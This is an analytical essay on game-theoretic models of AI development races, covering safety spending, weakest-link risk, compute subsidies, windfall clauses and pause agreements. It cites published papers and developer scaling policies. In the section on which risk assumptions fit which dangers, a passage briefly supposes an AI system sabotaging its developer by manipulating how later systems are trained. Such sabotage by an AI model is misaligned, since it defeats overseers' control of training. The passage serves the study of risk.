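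Suppose such a developer has a 10 per cent chance of winning and, if it wins, a 90 per cent chance of building a safe AI, while its reckless rival would have only a 10 per cent chance of building a safe one. The overall chance of a safe outcome is 18 per cent. As the developer shifts its budget from safety to speed until it matches its rival's split, its chance of winning rises steadily to 50 per cent and its chance of building a safe AI falls steadily to 10 per cent.

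| Developer's chance of winning | Its safety if it wins | Overall chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 18% |
| 25% | 60% | 22.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |

The developer should speed up only while its chance of winning is below one in four. Its win helps only because its AI is safer than its rival's, and this advantage shrinks in proportion to ½ − p as p approaches one half. The benefit is therefore proportional to p · (½ − p), which is highest at p = ¼. (The condition in the original post contained an algebra mistake. A reader corrected it in the comments, and the post's author agreed.)

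When trade-offs are linear, the threshold doesn't depend on how reckless the rival is. A more reckless rival makes winning more valuable, but catching up with it means giving up more safety, and the two effects cancel exactly. Nonlinear trade-offs would move the threshold, but a developer that cut its safety to a reckless rival's level would still lose its reason for wanting to beat that rival.

In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks, Anthropic (2026) argues that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections. It reasons that the least careful developers would set the pace and responsible ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It says this situation has not yet arisen. The example supports part of this argument, because a careful developer that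 stops altogether gives up any chance of being the safe winner. But it supports going only part of the way towards the rival's speed, and no further at all for a developer that already has a better than one-in-four chance.

### Stakes that cancel out

So far the rival's choice has been fixed. A simple illustration, which doesn't come from any published paper, shows what happens when both sides choose. Two developers have a budget of 1 each. Developer i puts x_i into speed and the rest into safety, wins with probability x_i/(x_i + x_j), and has a safe AI with probability 1 − x_i if it wins. Only the winner can cause a disaster. A safe win by the rival is worth 0, and for the moment so is a disaster. Developer i's expected value is

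V_i · (1 − x_i) · x_i/(x_i + x_j)

The stake V_i multiplies the whole expression, so the division of the budget that is best for a stake of 1 is also best for a stake of 1,000. At the best division, a 1 per cent increase in speed effort raises the chance of winning by the same percentage as it lowers safety. Those percentages are 1 − p_i and x_i/(1 − x_i), so

x_i/(1 − x_i) = 1 − p_i

The ratio of a developer's speed effort to its safety effort equals its chance of losing. Both developers choose in the same way, so each loses half the time and puts 1/3 of its budget into speed and 2/3 into safety. The chance of disaster is 33 per cent, whether the stakes are equal or a hundred to one.

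In the standard contest with stakes of 100 and 25, the favourite spent four times as much as the underdog. When each developer divides a fixed budget between speed and safety, they spend the same amount on speed. The favourite cares more about winning, but it also cares more about winning safely, and it can only gain speed by giving up safety. The size of a developer's stake therefore affects how it divides the budget only relative to something else it cares about.

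Unlike a larger stake, a larger budget changes how a developer divides its spending. Suppose one developer has a budget of 4 and the other a budget of 1, and each one's safety depends on the share of its budget it spends on safety. The richer developer puts 23 per cent into speed and the poorer one 41 per cent. The poorer developer will probably lose, and its safety matters only if it wins, so it gives up less by skimping on safety. It wins 30 per cent of the time, though it has a fifth of the total resources.

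The value 1/3 depends on safety rising linearly with spending. If safety rose with the square root of spending, the stakes would still cancel out, but each developer would put half its budget into speed, and the chance of disaster would be 29 per cent.

### A bold developer against a cautious one

Now add a disaster loss. With a loss-to-stake ratio of d_i, developer i's expected value, measured in units of its stake, is

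p_i · (1 − x_i) − d_i · (p_i · x_i + p_j · x_j)

This has the same form as the payoff in the winner-only variant of Jensen and colleagues' model, without the cost of buying computing power.

When extra speed takes a win from the rival, the developer gains its own chance of a safe AI, 1 − x_i. The chance of disaster in those cases also changes from x_j to x_i, which is worth d_i · (x_j − x_i). Against this, every unit moved out of safety costs 1 + d_i in the cases where the developer would have won anyway, because a safe win turns into a disaster. An additional unit of speed raises the chance of winning by x_j/(x_i + x_j)². At the best choice, gain and cost balance:

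x_j/(x_i + x_j)² · [1 − x_i + d_i · (x_j − x_i)] = (1 + d_i) · x_i/(x_i + x_j)

Multiplying out gives

(1 + d_i)(x_i² + 2x_i · x_j) = x_j + d_i · x_j²

If both developers have the same ratio d, their speed efforts are equal and the condition reduces to x = 1/(3 + 2d), which is also the chance of disaster. This is 1/3 when the ratio is 0, as before, and 1/9 when it is 3.

The last row of the table shows the joint solution to the two conditions for a bold developer with a ratio of 0 and a cautious one with a ratio of 3.

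| Loss-to-stake ratios | Speed efforts | First developer's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.33 and 0.33 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 and 3 | 0.11 and 0.11 | 50% | 11% |
| 0 and 3 | 0.28 and 0.17 | 61% | 24% |

The cautious developer puts over 50% more into speed than it would against another cautious developer, while the bold one puts in about a sixth less than it would against another bold one.

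If the cautious developer starts at 0.11, the bold developer's best reply is 0.24. The cautious one then moves to 0.16, the bold one to 0.27, and the cautious one to 0.17. After a few more rounds, neither has a reason to move. The cautious developer shifts toward speed for two reasons. It wins less often against a faster rival, so it loses less by cutting safety. Its rival is also now the more dangerous of the two, so winning in the rival's place prevents some disasters.

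The bold developer is indifferent to disaster in itself, so only its chance of losing matters to it. That chance falls from 50 to 39 per cent when it faces a cautious rival, so it can put more effort into making its own win safe. Its safety effort still falls well short of the cautious developer's.

In the standard contest, a developer that is behind reduces its effort when the leader pushes harder, because easing off saves money. With a fixed budget, each developer always responds to more speed from its rival with more speed of its own. Easing off would only shift money to making its own victory safer, and its rival's extra speed has made that victory less likely.

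Caution helps less when the contest is more decisive. For two developers with the same ratio d, the speed effort at any α is α/(α + 2 + 2d). At α = 1, raising both ratios from 0 to 3 cuts the chance of disaster from 33 to 11 per cent. At α = 8, it cuts it from 80 to 50 per cent, and as α rises without limit, both figures approach 100 per cent. Unlike in the standard contest, developers never start to randomise or stay out, however high α is, because staying out wouldn't save them anything.

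How much of the cautious developer's speed effort could it defend purely on safety grounds? A developer that cared about nothing except avoiding disaster would, by the same condition with an unlimited d, put √2 − 1 times as much into speed as its rival, or about 41 per cent. Against the bold developer's 0.28, that is 0.12. The chance of disaster would be 28 per cent if the cautious developer stayed out, 23 per cent if it chose 0.12, and 24 per cent at the 0.17 it actually chooses. So about two-thirds of its speed effort can be defended this way and the last third is for winning. (Under weakest-link risk none of it would make the world safer.)

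The bold developer responds fairly weakly to restraint, and so do the developers in Gan's three-developer model. If one of them cuts capability research to almost nothing, the other two still spend 35 per cent of their computing power on it, down from 50. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 per cent, whereas it would fall to 6 per cent if all three slowed down together. However, when one developer slows down slightly from a common pace, the other two ease off if the prize for leading is more than three times what each company keeps anyway, and speed up if it is less.

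### Racing or pausing

A government may not be able to adjust safety by small amounts. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either pause to maximise safety or race, with an assumed 15 per cent chance of disaster if they race and win. A state that pauses can still win, but a state that races while its rival pauses gets a head start. The odds of winning follow the logit form, with a parameter σ that measures technological uncertainty. As σ approaches zero, the slightest lead decides the race.

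The payoffs also give some value to a rival's safe win, but the conditions for pausing depend on the payoffs only through the loss-to-stake ratio. These are the lowest ratios at which pausing is worthwhile for two equally capable states:

| Uncertainty, σ | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Close to 0 | 2.3 | No ratio is high enough |

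Between the two figures in each row, the game has two equilibria, one in which both states pause and one in which both race, and each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Roussel and colleagues call this a game of trust.

In the bottom row, the risk of disaster rises in a single large step, yet a mutual pause can survive. A state that breaks the pause raises its chance of a safe win from 50 to 85 per cent, but it also introduces a 15 per cent risk of disaster. That is a bad trade for any state with a ratio above 35/15, or about 2.3. The race to the bottom needed steps small enough to add almost no risk, and none are available here. But once the rival is racing, the risk is 15 per cent whether or not a state joins in, so a state that keeps pausing gives up its chance of winning without reducing the risk.

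This suggests that an agreement with a few widely spaced safety levels could hold where one with a sliding scale would gradually weaken. The model can't establish that, because it assumes small violations are impossible, and real developers can usually find a way to skimp slightly on safety.

### When the budget isn't fixed, or the rival's success has value

If developers buy their resources, the size of the stake matters again. Jensen and colleagues subtract the price of computing power from each developer's payoff, so doubling both the stake and the disaster loss has the same effect as halving that price.

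A budget can also grow with past success. One reader of the 2018 post raised this objection and proposed a game of hundreds of rounds, in which each round's investment in capability brings in the resources for the next. A company that has to show investors a better product every few months can't treat this year's budget as fixed. The one-shot calculation leaves out this benefit of speed, which applies even to a developer that doesn't care about finishing first.

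Developers also serve customers, so what they take from speed doesn't all have to go to safety. In Gan's model, when a rule makes every company raise its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the companies move their remaining computing power out of customer services, and capability research rises from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 54 per cent, but some of the added safety goes to offsetting the risk from faster research.

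Finally, a developer may see some value in a rival's safe win. Suppose both developers in the illustration value their own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, and raise the value they place on the other's safe AI from 0 to 0.75. Each one's stake falls to 0.25 and its disaster loss rises to 0.75, so the ratio of disaster loss to stake goes from 0 to 3 and the chance of disaster drops from 33 to 11 per cent. This happens even though both still value a disaster at 0 and making AI safe takes as much effort as before. More rivals would shift budgets back towards speed, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found for an industry with a fixed pool of resources.

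## Whose stakes decide how dangerous the race becomes?

The fixed-budget race between a bold developer and a cautious one assumed winner-only risk, and both developers' attitudes to risk affected the chance of disaster. Polborn finds that under weakest-link risk, every developer becomes equally reckless, and only the boldest developer's stake affects how reckless they all are.

### Restraint as the choice

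Each developer in Polborn's model builds its own version of the same technology and decides how tightly to restrict it. For AI, x measures how much autonomy the developer gives its system. More autonomy makes the system stronger, so x replaces speed effort in the Tullock formula. Loosening the restrictions carries no direct penalty.

Nobody knows where on this scale the danger threshold lies. F(x) is the probability that a system with freedom x crosses it. Under weakest-link risk, the probability of disaster is therefore F at the highest x that any developer chooses.

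This probability describes ignorance about a single fact, so two countries that each test the same bomb run no more risk of igniting the atmosphere than one country does. As Polborn points out, any given simulation of an atomic bomb either shows the atmosphere igniting or doesn't, and the uncertainty is whether the physicists have chosen the right simulation. They have sometimes chosen wrongly. One early hydrogen bomb released two and a half times the energy its designers had calculated, because they had treated one form of lithium in the fuel as almost inert.

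A disaster is worth −1 to every developer, losing safely is worth 0, and winning safely is worth π. In the terms used so far, π is V/D, the inverse of the loss-to-stake ratio, so a bold developer has a high π. A developer with π = 1 would be indifferent between losing safely for certain and a coin toss between winning safely and disaster.

### Why everyone matches the boldest

Any developer whose system is less free than the freest one can raise its chance of winning by loosening its restrictions slightly. The chance of disaster stays the same, because it depends only on the freest system. The developer therefore does better to keep loosening until it has caught up. So in any pure equilibrium, all developers choose the same level of freedom, however different their stakes are.

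The argument holds even for a developer that fears disaster a million times more than it wants to win, because catching up adds nothing to the danger it already faces. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the timing of deployment. In its model, a disaster hurts winner and loser alike, so the size of the disaster cancels out of their decisions and both race as if there were no risk. In Polborn's model, the size drops out only for developers below the top, because a developer that goes beyond all the others adds to the danger and has to weigh it.

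A common level can last only if no developer wants to go beyond it. Going beyond it would raise the chance of disaster by the same amount whichever developer did it, and would have the same effect on that developer's chance of surviving and winning. Only the value of winning differs, so if the move isn't worthwhile for the developer with the highest π, it isn't worthwhile for anyone. The highest π therefore determines which common levels can last, even if the other developers become far more cautious.

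The same comparison gives a formula. When N developers are level, each has a 1/N chance of winning if there is no disaster. Making its system 1 per cent freer raises a developer's chance by α · (N − 1)/N² percentage points, and each point is worth π. It also lowers the chance of survival by ε per cent, where ε is what Polborn calls the survival elasticity. Losing survival costs the developer 1 for the disaster itself and π/N for the prize it could have expected. The boldest developer stays put only if the gain is no greater than the cost:

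(N − 1)/N² · π/(1 + π/N) · α ≤ ε(x)

The left side is the incentive to loosen safety further, which grows with the boldest developer's π and with the decisiveness of the contest. The right side is the danger added by loosening safety slightly more.

### Two developers, one bold and one cautious

Suppose that freedom, x, runs from 0 to 1 and the chance of disaster is x/2, so an unrestricted system carries a 50 per cent risk. The survival elasticity is then (x/2)/(1 − x/2). With two developers, α = 1 and π = 1, the left side of the condition is 1/6. The two sides are equal at x = 2/7, where the chance of disaster is 1/7, or about 14 per cent. At any lower x, a developer with π = 1 would loosen restrictions further.

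If both developers have π = 0.1, the lowest level that can last is about 0.05 and the chance of disaster is 2 per cent. If one has π = 1 and the other π = 0.1, the figures are 2/7 and 14 per cent, the same as for two bold developers.

To see how the cautious developer ends up there, suppose both start at 0.05. The bold one's best move is to 0.17, which raises its chance of winning if there is no disaster from 50 to 79 per cent, and the risk of disaster from 2 to 9 per cent. The cautious one follows, because it faces that 9 per cent risk whether it follows or not. The bold one then goes to 0.26 to regain a lead, the cautious one follows again, and they approach 2/7 in ever smaller steps. By then their chances of winning are equal again, but both are worse off. In units of the loss from a disaster, the bold developer's expected payoff has fallen from 0.47 to 0.29 and the cautious one's from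 0.03 to −0.10, so the cautious one would have been better off losing for certain with no disaster.

A more decisive contest makes this worse. With π = 1, restraint disappears at α = 6, where the only equilibrium is complete freedom and a 50 per cent chance of disaster. With π = 0.1 for both developers, restraint survives until α reaches 42. Polborn proves that for any positive π, some finite α removes all restraint, so fear of disaster can raise the α at which this happens but cannot prevent it. Boldness alone does less damage. At α = 1, even a developer with no disaster loss would stop at a 33 per cent risk, because a disaster would deprive it of the prize.

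Developers match each other this completely only because loosening precautions requires no spending. If additional strength requires chips and staff, a developer that is behind has to spend money to catch up, and Polborn accepts that one with a much lower stake may then stay behind. The model therefore suits decisions about how long an AI agent may work without human approval better than decisions about how large a system to build. It also covers only precautions that weaken the product. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for severe risks, states that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability. Where that holds, a cautious developer can keep its safeguards without falling behind.

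### Will developers settle on the safest level?

The condition gives the lowest level that can last, but higher levels can last too. In the example with a bold developer, every common level from 2/7 to 1 is an equilibrium, and the chance of disaster ranges from 14 to 50 per cent. Even when both systems have complete freedom, a developer that tightened its restrictions alone would lose strength while its rival's system remained just as dangerous.

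All the developers rank these levels in the same order, though, because when they all choose the same level, their chances of winning are equal and more freedom only adds danger. This gives some support to an argument Hirshleifer made in 1983, and restated in *From weakest-link to best-shot: Correction* (1985), about goods, such as a sea wall, that are only as good as the smallest contribution. In his argument, each person matches the others' contributions up to the most they would ever want to give. Hirshleifer expected people to settle at the highest contribution all of them would match.

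Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the same idea to computer security. The person with the least to gain from reliability, relative to the cost of effort, determines how reliable the system is, because anyone else's additional effort would be wasted. If people act one after another and can see what earlier ones did, only the best equilibrium remains. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) found strong laboratory support for the weakest-link prediction, but its subjects also acted in turn, whereas AI developers have no fixed order and can change their minds.

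Polborn's model includes a prize for doing less than the others, which Hirshleifer's and Varian's models lack. This prize leads developers to give up precautions that cost them nothing to keep, and it makes even the safest equilibrium fairly dangerous.

Polborn suggests in a footnote that taking turns would leave only the safest equilibrium in the AI model as well. In the example, that is correct when both developers have π = 1, but not when one is cautious. If the bold developer moves first and can't revise its choice, its best choice is 0.05. The cautious developer will match that level but not exceed it, so the chance of disaster is 2 per cent instead of 14. This commitment also raises the bold developer's expected payoff from 0.29 to 0.47. Once its rival had matched it, however, the bold developer would want to jump to 0.17. Its restraint is credible only if something prevents that jump,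 and a company can loosen restrictions on software very quickly.

### What developers say they will do

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules that depend on how careful their rivals are. OpenAI may relax its safeguards against a particular danger if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with high or critical capability in that area without comparable protection. It must first conclude that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Polborn's developers follow similar reasoning when they match the freest system, but they go all the way to their rival's level. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the other developer and to announce the change publicly. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for complying with new laws and described the older one as still the foundation of its approach.

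Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to match or exceed its competitors' precautions, and to delay its own development if necessary, when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. One careless competitor would end that obligation, much as one bold developer can undo restraint in Polborn's model. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

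Anthropic also promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. No developer has such a lead in Polborn's equilibria. The promise would matter most in a race where one developer is well ahead on research or computing power, a case the model leaves out.

### When a third developer helps

Polborn concludes that a race is most dangerous with two developers and that adding more reduces recklessness. This is because a small increase in strength is less likely to beat several rivals than one, while a disaster is just as bad for a developer however many others suffer it. Most other shared harms, such as pollution, get worse with more participants.

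Polborn's formal result assumes that π is no higher than 1, and the condition shows why. When α = 1, adding a third developer changes the condition's left side from π/(4 + 2π) to 2π/(9 + 3π), which is a decrease only if π is below 1. In the example, a third developer reduces the chance of disaster from 2.3 to 2.1 per cent when π is 0.1, leaves it at 14 per cent when π is 1, and raises it from 23 to 25 per cent when π is 3.

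Polborn considers the assumption mild, because almost nobody would accept an even chance of the end of the world for a prize. That seems right if life goes on as before for the loser. But a developer that thinks its rival's victory would be almost as bad as a disaster can have a much higher π. The distrustful developer described earlier, which rated a rival's safe win at only 10 out of 100, has a π of 9.

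A newcomer's boldness matters more than the number of developers. If a third developer with π = 1 joins two with π = 0.1, the chance of disaster rises from 2 to 14 per cent. Varian finds that when people differ in costs, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more take part, because the worst member of a larger group is likely to be worse. This effect is probably the stronger one in AI, because the developers that most want to win are also the most likely to enter the race.

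The condition is also mathematically incomplete, because it rules out profitable small steps beyond the common level but not profitable large jumps. This makes no difference for two developers in the example. When there are many developers and the contest is highly decisive, a large jump can be profitable even if a small step isn't, because it overtakes everyone at once. Polborn plots the chance of disaster for π = 0.1 and α = 30 using the condition alone. The right-hand column below also rules out profitable jumps.

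| Number of developers | Chance of disaster, small steps only | Chance of disaster, jumps included |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 42% |
| 3 | 39% | 40% |
| 10 | 21% | 34% |

Additional developers still reduce the danger here, but by much less than Polborn's chart suggests.

### The same developers under other kinds of risk

The next table returns to two developers and α = 1. A bold developer has π = 1, a cautious one has π = 0.1, and a system with freedom x still has a chance of x/2 of being disastrous. Only the assumption about whose system can cause the disaster changes. (The weakest-link figures assume that developers settle on the safest equilibrium.)

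| Risk assumption | Two bold developers | One bold, one cautious | Two cautious developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 14% | 14% | 2% |
| Winner-only | 20% | 12% | 4% |
| Independent | 27% | 8% | 5% |

Replacing one of two bold developers with a cautious one makes no difference under weakest-link risk. It cuts the danger by more than a third under winner-only risk and by more than two-thirds under independent risk.

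Under winner-only risk, the bold developer chooses a freedom of 0.29 and the cautious one 0.17. The cautious developer doesn't match the bold one because giving its system more freedom would make its own victory more dangerous. Under independent risk, the bold developer chooses 0.14 and the cautious one 0.03. Any freedom the cautious developer gives its system now adds to the total danger, so it gives much less. If there is no disaster, the bold developer then wins 84 per cent of the time, so it has little to gain from further risks.

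Roussel and colleagues also find that unequal positions can produce unequal caution in their model of two states. A frontrunner that fears catastrophe may pause because it will probably win anyway. Under weakest-link risk, such a pause would not improve safety unless the other state also held back.

### Which assumption fits which danger

Anthropic's policy lists several dangers, and no single risk assumption fits them all. One danger is that AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons. Weakest-link reasoning fits this case well because an attacker needs only one capable model that will help, so the developer with the weakest safeguards largely determines the risk. But competition may put less pressure on these safeguards than on others, because few paying customers want help with weapons.

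Another danger is that an AI system sabotages the company that uses it, for example by manipulating how the company trains later systems. If one company's poor training or monitoring causes the sabotage, the risk is better described as independent, and a careful company does reduce the total danger. If every company's training methods share an unknown flaw, the danger is closer to Polborn's common threshold.

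The assumption of winner-only risk fits best if AI that automates AI research lets one developer pull far ahead. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that such a lead would last, since rivals might copy, steal or independently discover the leader's capabilities. Several developers would then have similar systems, and the risk would no longer depend only on the original winner's safety.

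Some dangers fit none of the three assumptions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control to AI systems, and catastrophes that build up from smaller harms. If the harms from many developers add up, Varian's total-effort case is a closer match, because reliability there depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. The participant with the most to gain from reliability, relative to the cost of effort, does all the work, and their stake determines the level of safety. But Varian's model has no contest, so that participant doesn't fall behind by doing all the work, as an AI developer might.

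## Does subsidising one developer or sharing the prize make the race safer?

A government can change what a developer pays for computing power or how much of the prize it keeps, though it can't easily change how much the developer wants to win. Computing subsidies already exist. According to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), Beijing gives 100 million yuan a year to companies that offer large AI models. Shenzhen gives 500 million and covers up to half of a company's computing costs.

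### A race in which developers buy computing power

Jensen and colleagues built their model to work out what such subsidies do to safety. Each developer buys computing power at a price of r per unit and divides it between performance, X_p, and safety, X_s. Performance and safety then follow two production functions:

p = B · X_p^β

s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

In the paper's notation, the exponents β and α measure how fast performance and safety grow with computing power, and B and A measure how productive the developer is at each. Here α does not mean decisiveness. The odds of avoiding a disaster are s to 1, so s = 9 means a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one.

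The exponent θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. At θ = 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding disaster unless the developer also spends more on safety. At θ = 0, performance has no effect on safety, and below zero, higher performance makes safety easier. Jensen and colleagues suggest driverless cars as a possible example, since few people would buy one that wasn't both capable and safe.

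A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance, as in the Tullock formula. In the base case, each developer may cause a disaster independently, and its payoff is

σ · q − (1 − σ) · d − r · (X_s + X_p)

where σ is the chance that nobody causes a disaster and d is the loss if somebody does. A safe win is worth 1.

Jensen and colleagues solve these equations by computer because they cannot be solved by hand in general. The program starts from a guess, finds each developer's best response to the others' latest choices, and repeats this until the choices stop changing. They accept a claim if it holds for every combination of parameters they try, so their four claims have not been proved in general.

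### What a higher stake amounts to

Every developer in the paper has a stake of 1. Its results can still be read as results about unequal stakes, although this is an inference that Jensen and colleagues don't draw. With a stake of V and a disaster loss of D, the payoff is V · σ · q − (1 − σ) · D − r · (X_s + X_p). Dividing by V doesn't change which choice is best, and it gives

σ · q − (1 − σ) · (D/V) − (r/V) · (X_s + X_p)

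A developer whose stake doubles behaves as if computing power cost half as much and a disaster were half as bad, while a subsidy only makes computing power cheaper.

An example calculated from the model's equations shows that the difference matters. Two developers start with d = 1 and a computing price of 1, where α = β = 0.5, θ = 1, A = 10 and B = 1.

| Change for the first developer | Its chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
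|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 16.7% |
| Computing power at half price | 58% | 16.5% |
| Computing power at a tenth of the price | 74% | 14.8% |
| Stake doubled, disaster loss unchanged | 60% | 17.9% |

Halving the price of one developer's chips through a subsidy makes this race very slightly safer, while doubling its stake makes the race more dangerous, even though both raise its chance of winning by a similar amount. The added danger from doubling the stake comes entirely from the lower loss-to-stake ratio.

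### When cheap computing power is dangerous

If the developers are identical and all pay the same price, more expensive computing power makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose a price rise leads every developer to halve its computing power for both safety and performance. Less safety work lowers s, but lower performance raises it when θ is positive. With α = β = 0.5, the odds of avoiding disaster fall by 29 per cent at θ = 0, stay the same at θ = 1, and rise by 41 per cent at θ = 2.

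A general subsidy for computing power, or a steady fall in the price of chips, is good for safety if safety work keeps up with performance and bad if it doesn't. There is little evidence on whether it does. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments in which results on some safety tests improved steadily with computing power, but those tests are weak evidence about the odds of a disaster.

### Backing a single developer

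Their most hopeful claim is that a large enough subsidy to one developer can bring the chance of disaster as close to zero as one likes, if developers lose something from a disaster. Once its rivals can barely compete, the subsidised developer doesn't need to improve performance further and can use its cheap computing power for safety.

A discount has to be very large to make the race much safer. In the example, a 90 per cent discount removes only about a ninth of the danger. When θ is higher, a modest discount for one developer can make the race more dangerous, even though a larger one would make it safer.

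The claim also depends on a fixed prize. Performance affects who wins but not how much the winner gets, so a developer that is far ahead gains nothing from a better system. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the claim isn't strictly true if developers value performance for its own sake. A real company with no serious rivals could still earn more by releasing a more capable model, and might use its cheap computing power to build one.

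Rivals may also leave the race. In the example, a 99 per cent discount would make the rival better off abandoning performance altogether. The leader would then have no reason to stay ahead, and the rival would want to return. Jensen and colleagues warn that their model describes such cases poorly because it doesn't properly allow for developers entering or leaving the race.

### The more productive or the more careful?

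Suppose one developer gets twice as much performance as its rival from the same computing power, and a government can offer one of them a half-price subsidy. Under independent risk, which developer is the better one to subsidise depends on θ. When θ is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety, but widening the gap between them pushes the weaker one to invest less in it. The subsidy then does more good, or less harm, if it goes to the weaker developer.

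When θ is high, both developers are reluctant to spend on safety, and narrowing the gap between them intensifies the race. Subsidising the more productive developer is better than subsidising the other, because it relieves the more productive one of some competitive pressure. At the highest values of θ that Jensen and colleagues illustrate, however, it is better to subsidise neither.

Under winner-only risk, subsidising the more productive developer is better whenever θ is above −1, that is, unless performance greatly improves safety. A weaker developer that neglects safety does less harm under this assumption, because its mistakes matter only if it wins.

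In the model, a government can often make the race safer by subsidising the developer that worries less about disaster rather than the one that worries more. In the example, a bold developer has d = 1 and a cautious one has d = 2. Without a subsidy, the chance of disaster is 14.7 per cent. A half-price subsidy for the bold developer lowers it to 14.2 per cent, while the same subsidy for the cautious developer raises it to 14.8 per cent.

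The subsidy raises the cautious developer's chance of winning from 46 to 54 per cent and lowers its chance of causing a disaster from 6.7 to 6.6 per cent. But the bold developer, now behind, gives up some safety to keep up, and its chance of causing a disaster rises from 8.6 to 8.8 per cent. If the bold developer received the subsidy instead, it would be under less pressure, and the cautious developer would give up little safety in response.

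These differences are small and can reverse. When Jensen and colleagues made safety research ten times as productive and performance research half as productive, backing the cautious developer became the better choice at high values of θ. They found no simple rule for when this happens.

Developers may also disagree about how hard safety is, which the model represents as different beliefs about A. Under winner-only risk, if one developer thinks safety is trivially easy and the other doesn't, backing the one that thinks it is hard is always better. If their beliefs are closer together, backing the complacent one may be better. The rule fails under independent risk, where a complacent developer can cause a disaster whether it wins or not.

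None of this applies to a developer that cares only about safety, since it wouldn't trade safety for performance. These subsidies also come without conditions. A government could offer cheap computing power only for safety research, but it would have to check how the developer used it.

### Making the prize smaller

Reducing the reward for winning acts more directly on the reason for racing than subsidies do, since they leave that reward unchanged. In Gan's illustrative three-developer model, the prize for leading is worth three times what each company keeps whether or not it leads. If the two were equal, capability research would fall from 50 to 8 per cent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent. If the prize tripled instead, capability research would rise to 95 per cent and the chance of catastrophe to 81 per cent.

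One way to shrink the prize is to give some of it to the loser. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calculates how large the loser's share must be to stop two rivals from deploying AI too early. Suppose deployment costs 1, each side loses 10 in a disaster, and the AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. If the loser gets nothing, each side deploys as soon as the technology is worth 1.25, although the two together would do better to wait until it is worth 6.25. A 40 per cent share for the loser makes them wait that long. If each side loses 100 in a disaster, the loser's share must be 49 per cent.

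The worse the disaster, the closer the shares must be to equal, because the size of the disaster cancels out of each side's decision in that model and only a smaller gap between winning and losing can delay deployment.

### Promising to give the winnings away

The money could also go to charity or the public. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which developers promise to donate a large part of any enormous profits from AI. Bova and colleagues added this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which the developer with the highest score always wins and enmity, e, measures how bad a rival's victory is.

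The winner donates a fraction τ of the prize. A developer values the whole prize at 1 if it keeps it, at 1 − e if a rival keeps it, and at 1 − w if it goes to good causes. Because the donated part goes to the same causes whoever wins, losing matters less, and the developers behave as if their enmity were only

e · (1 − τ)/(1 − τ · w)

In the earlier example, a leader with a capability lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of only 0.2. Suppose both developers value donated money 70 per cent as much as money they keep, so that w is 0.3. If both promise to donate 85 per cent, their effective enmity falls to 0.1 and the leader can be completely safe without losing its lead.

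The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.74, even though it gives away most of the prize, because it no longer has an 80 per cent chance of ending up with nothing. The rival's rises from 0.10 to 0.67.

Developers could also sign the clause before anyone knows who is ahead. In the paper's base case, two developers with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2 face a 23 per cent chance of disaster. A promise to donate the whole prize reduces this to zero, and both developers expect to gain from it if w is at most about 0.4. With five developers, the chance of disaster without a clause is 45 per cent and the limit on w rises to 0.67. They would then sign even if they thought donating the prize somewhat worse than letting a rival keep it. In general, developers gain more from signing when the race is more dangerous.

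Bova and colleagues also checked whether developers would want to withdraw once they knew their positions. In most cases they wouldn't, although the leader would usually want to negotiate a smaller donation.

The clause takes effect only if every developer signs, so none of them can enjoy the safer race without making the promise. The bigger problem is making the winner pay, because a company with the most powerful AI in the world might be able to frustrate any court that tried to force it to. The clause also needs a prize that the winner can hand over, such as profits or shares, and a government racing for military superiority has nothing similar to donate.

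The complete safety in these examples depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. In a Tullock contest, developers respond less strongly. In the earlier fixed-budget illustration, placing a high value on the rival's success cut the chance of disaster by only two-thirds.

Bova and colleagues assume every developer has the same enmity. If enmities differed and everyone knew everyone's capability, the same reasoning implies that the runner-up's enmity would determine how safe the leader could be and still win. A windfall clause would then do little for safety unless it made the leader's victory acceptable to the runner-up.

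### When a state would rather pause

Roussel and colleagues ask how small the prize has to be, or how bad the disaster, before a state prefers not to race. In their model of two states, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and losing control of the AI is worth −C. A state's stake is therefore W, the winner's advantage, and its disaster loss is C + 1 − W.

The earlier thresholds for pausing apply to equally capable states. When one state leads, the two states' thresholds move in opposite directions. The next table, calculated from the paper's formulas with low technological uncertainty (σ = 0.1), gives the lowest loss-to-stake ratio at which each state prefers to pause. The first column is the frontrunner's chance of winning if both states pause or both race.

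| Frontrunner's chance | Frontrunner, if rival pauses | Frontrunner, if rival races | Laggard, if rival pauses | Laggard, if rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
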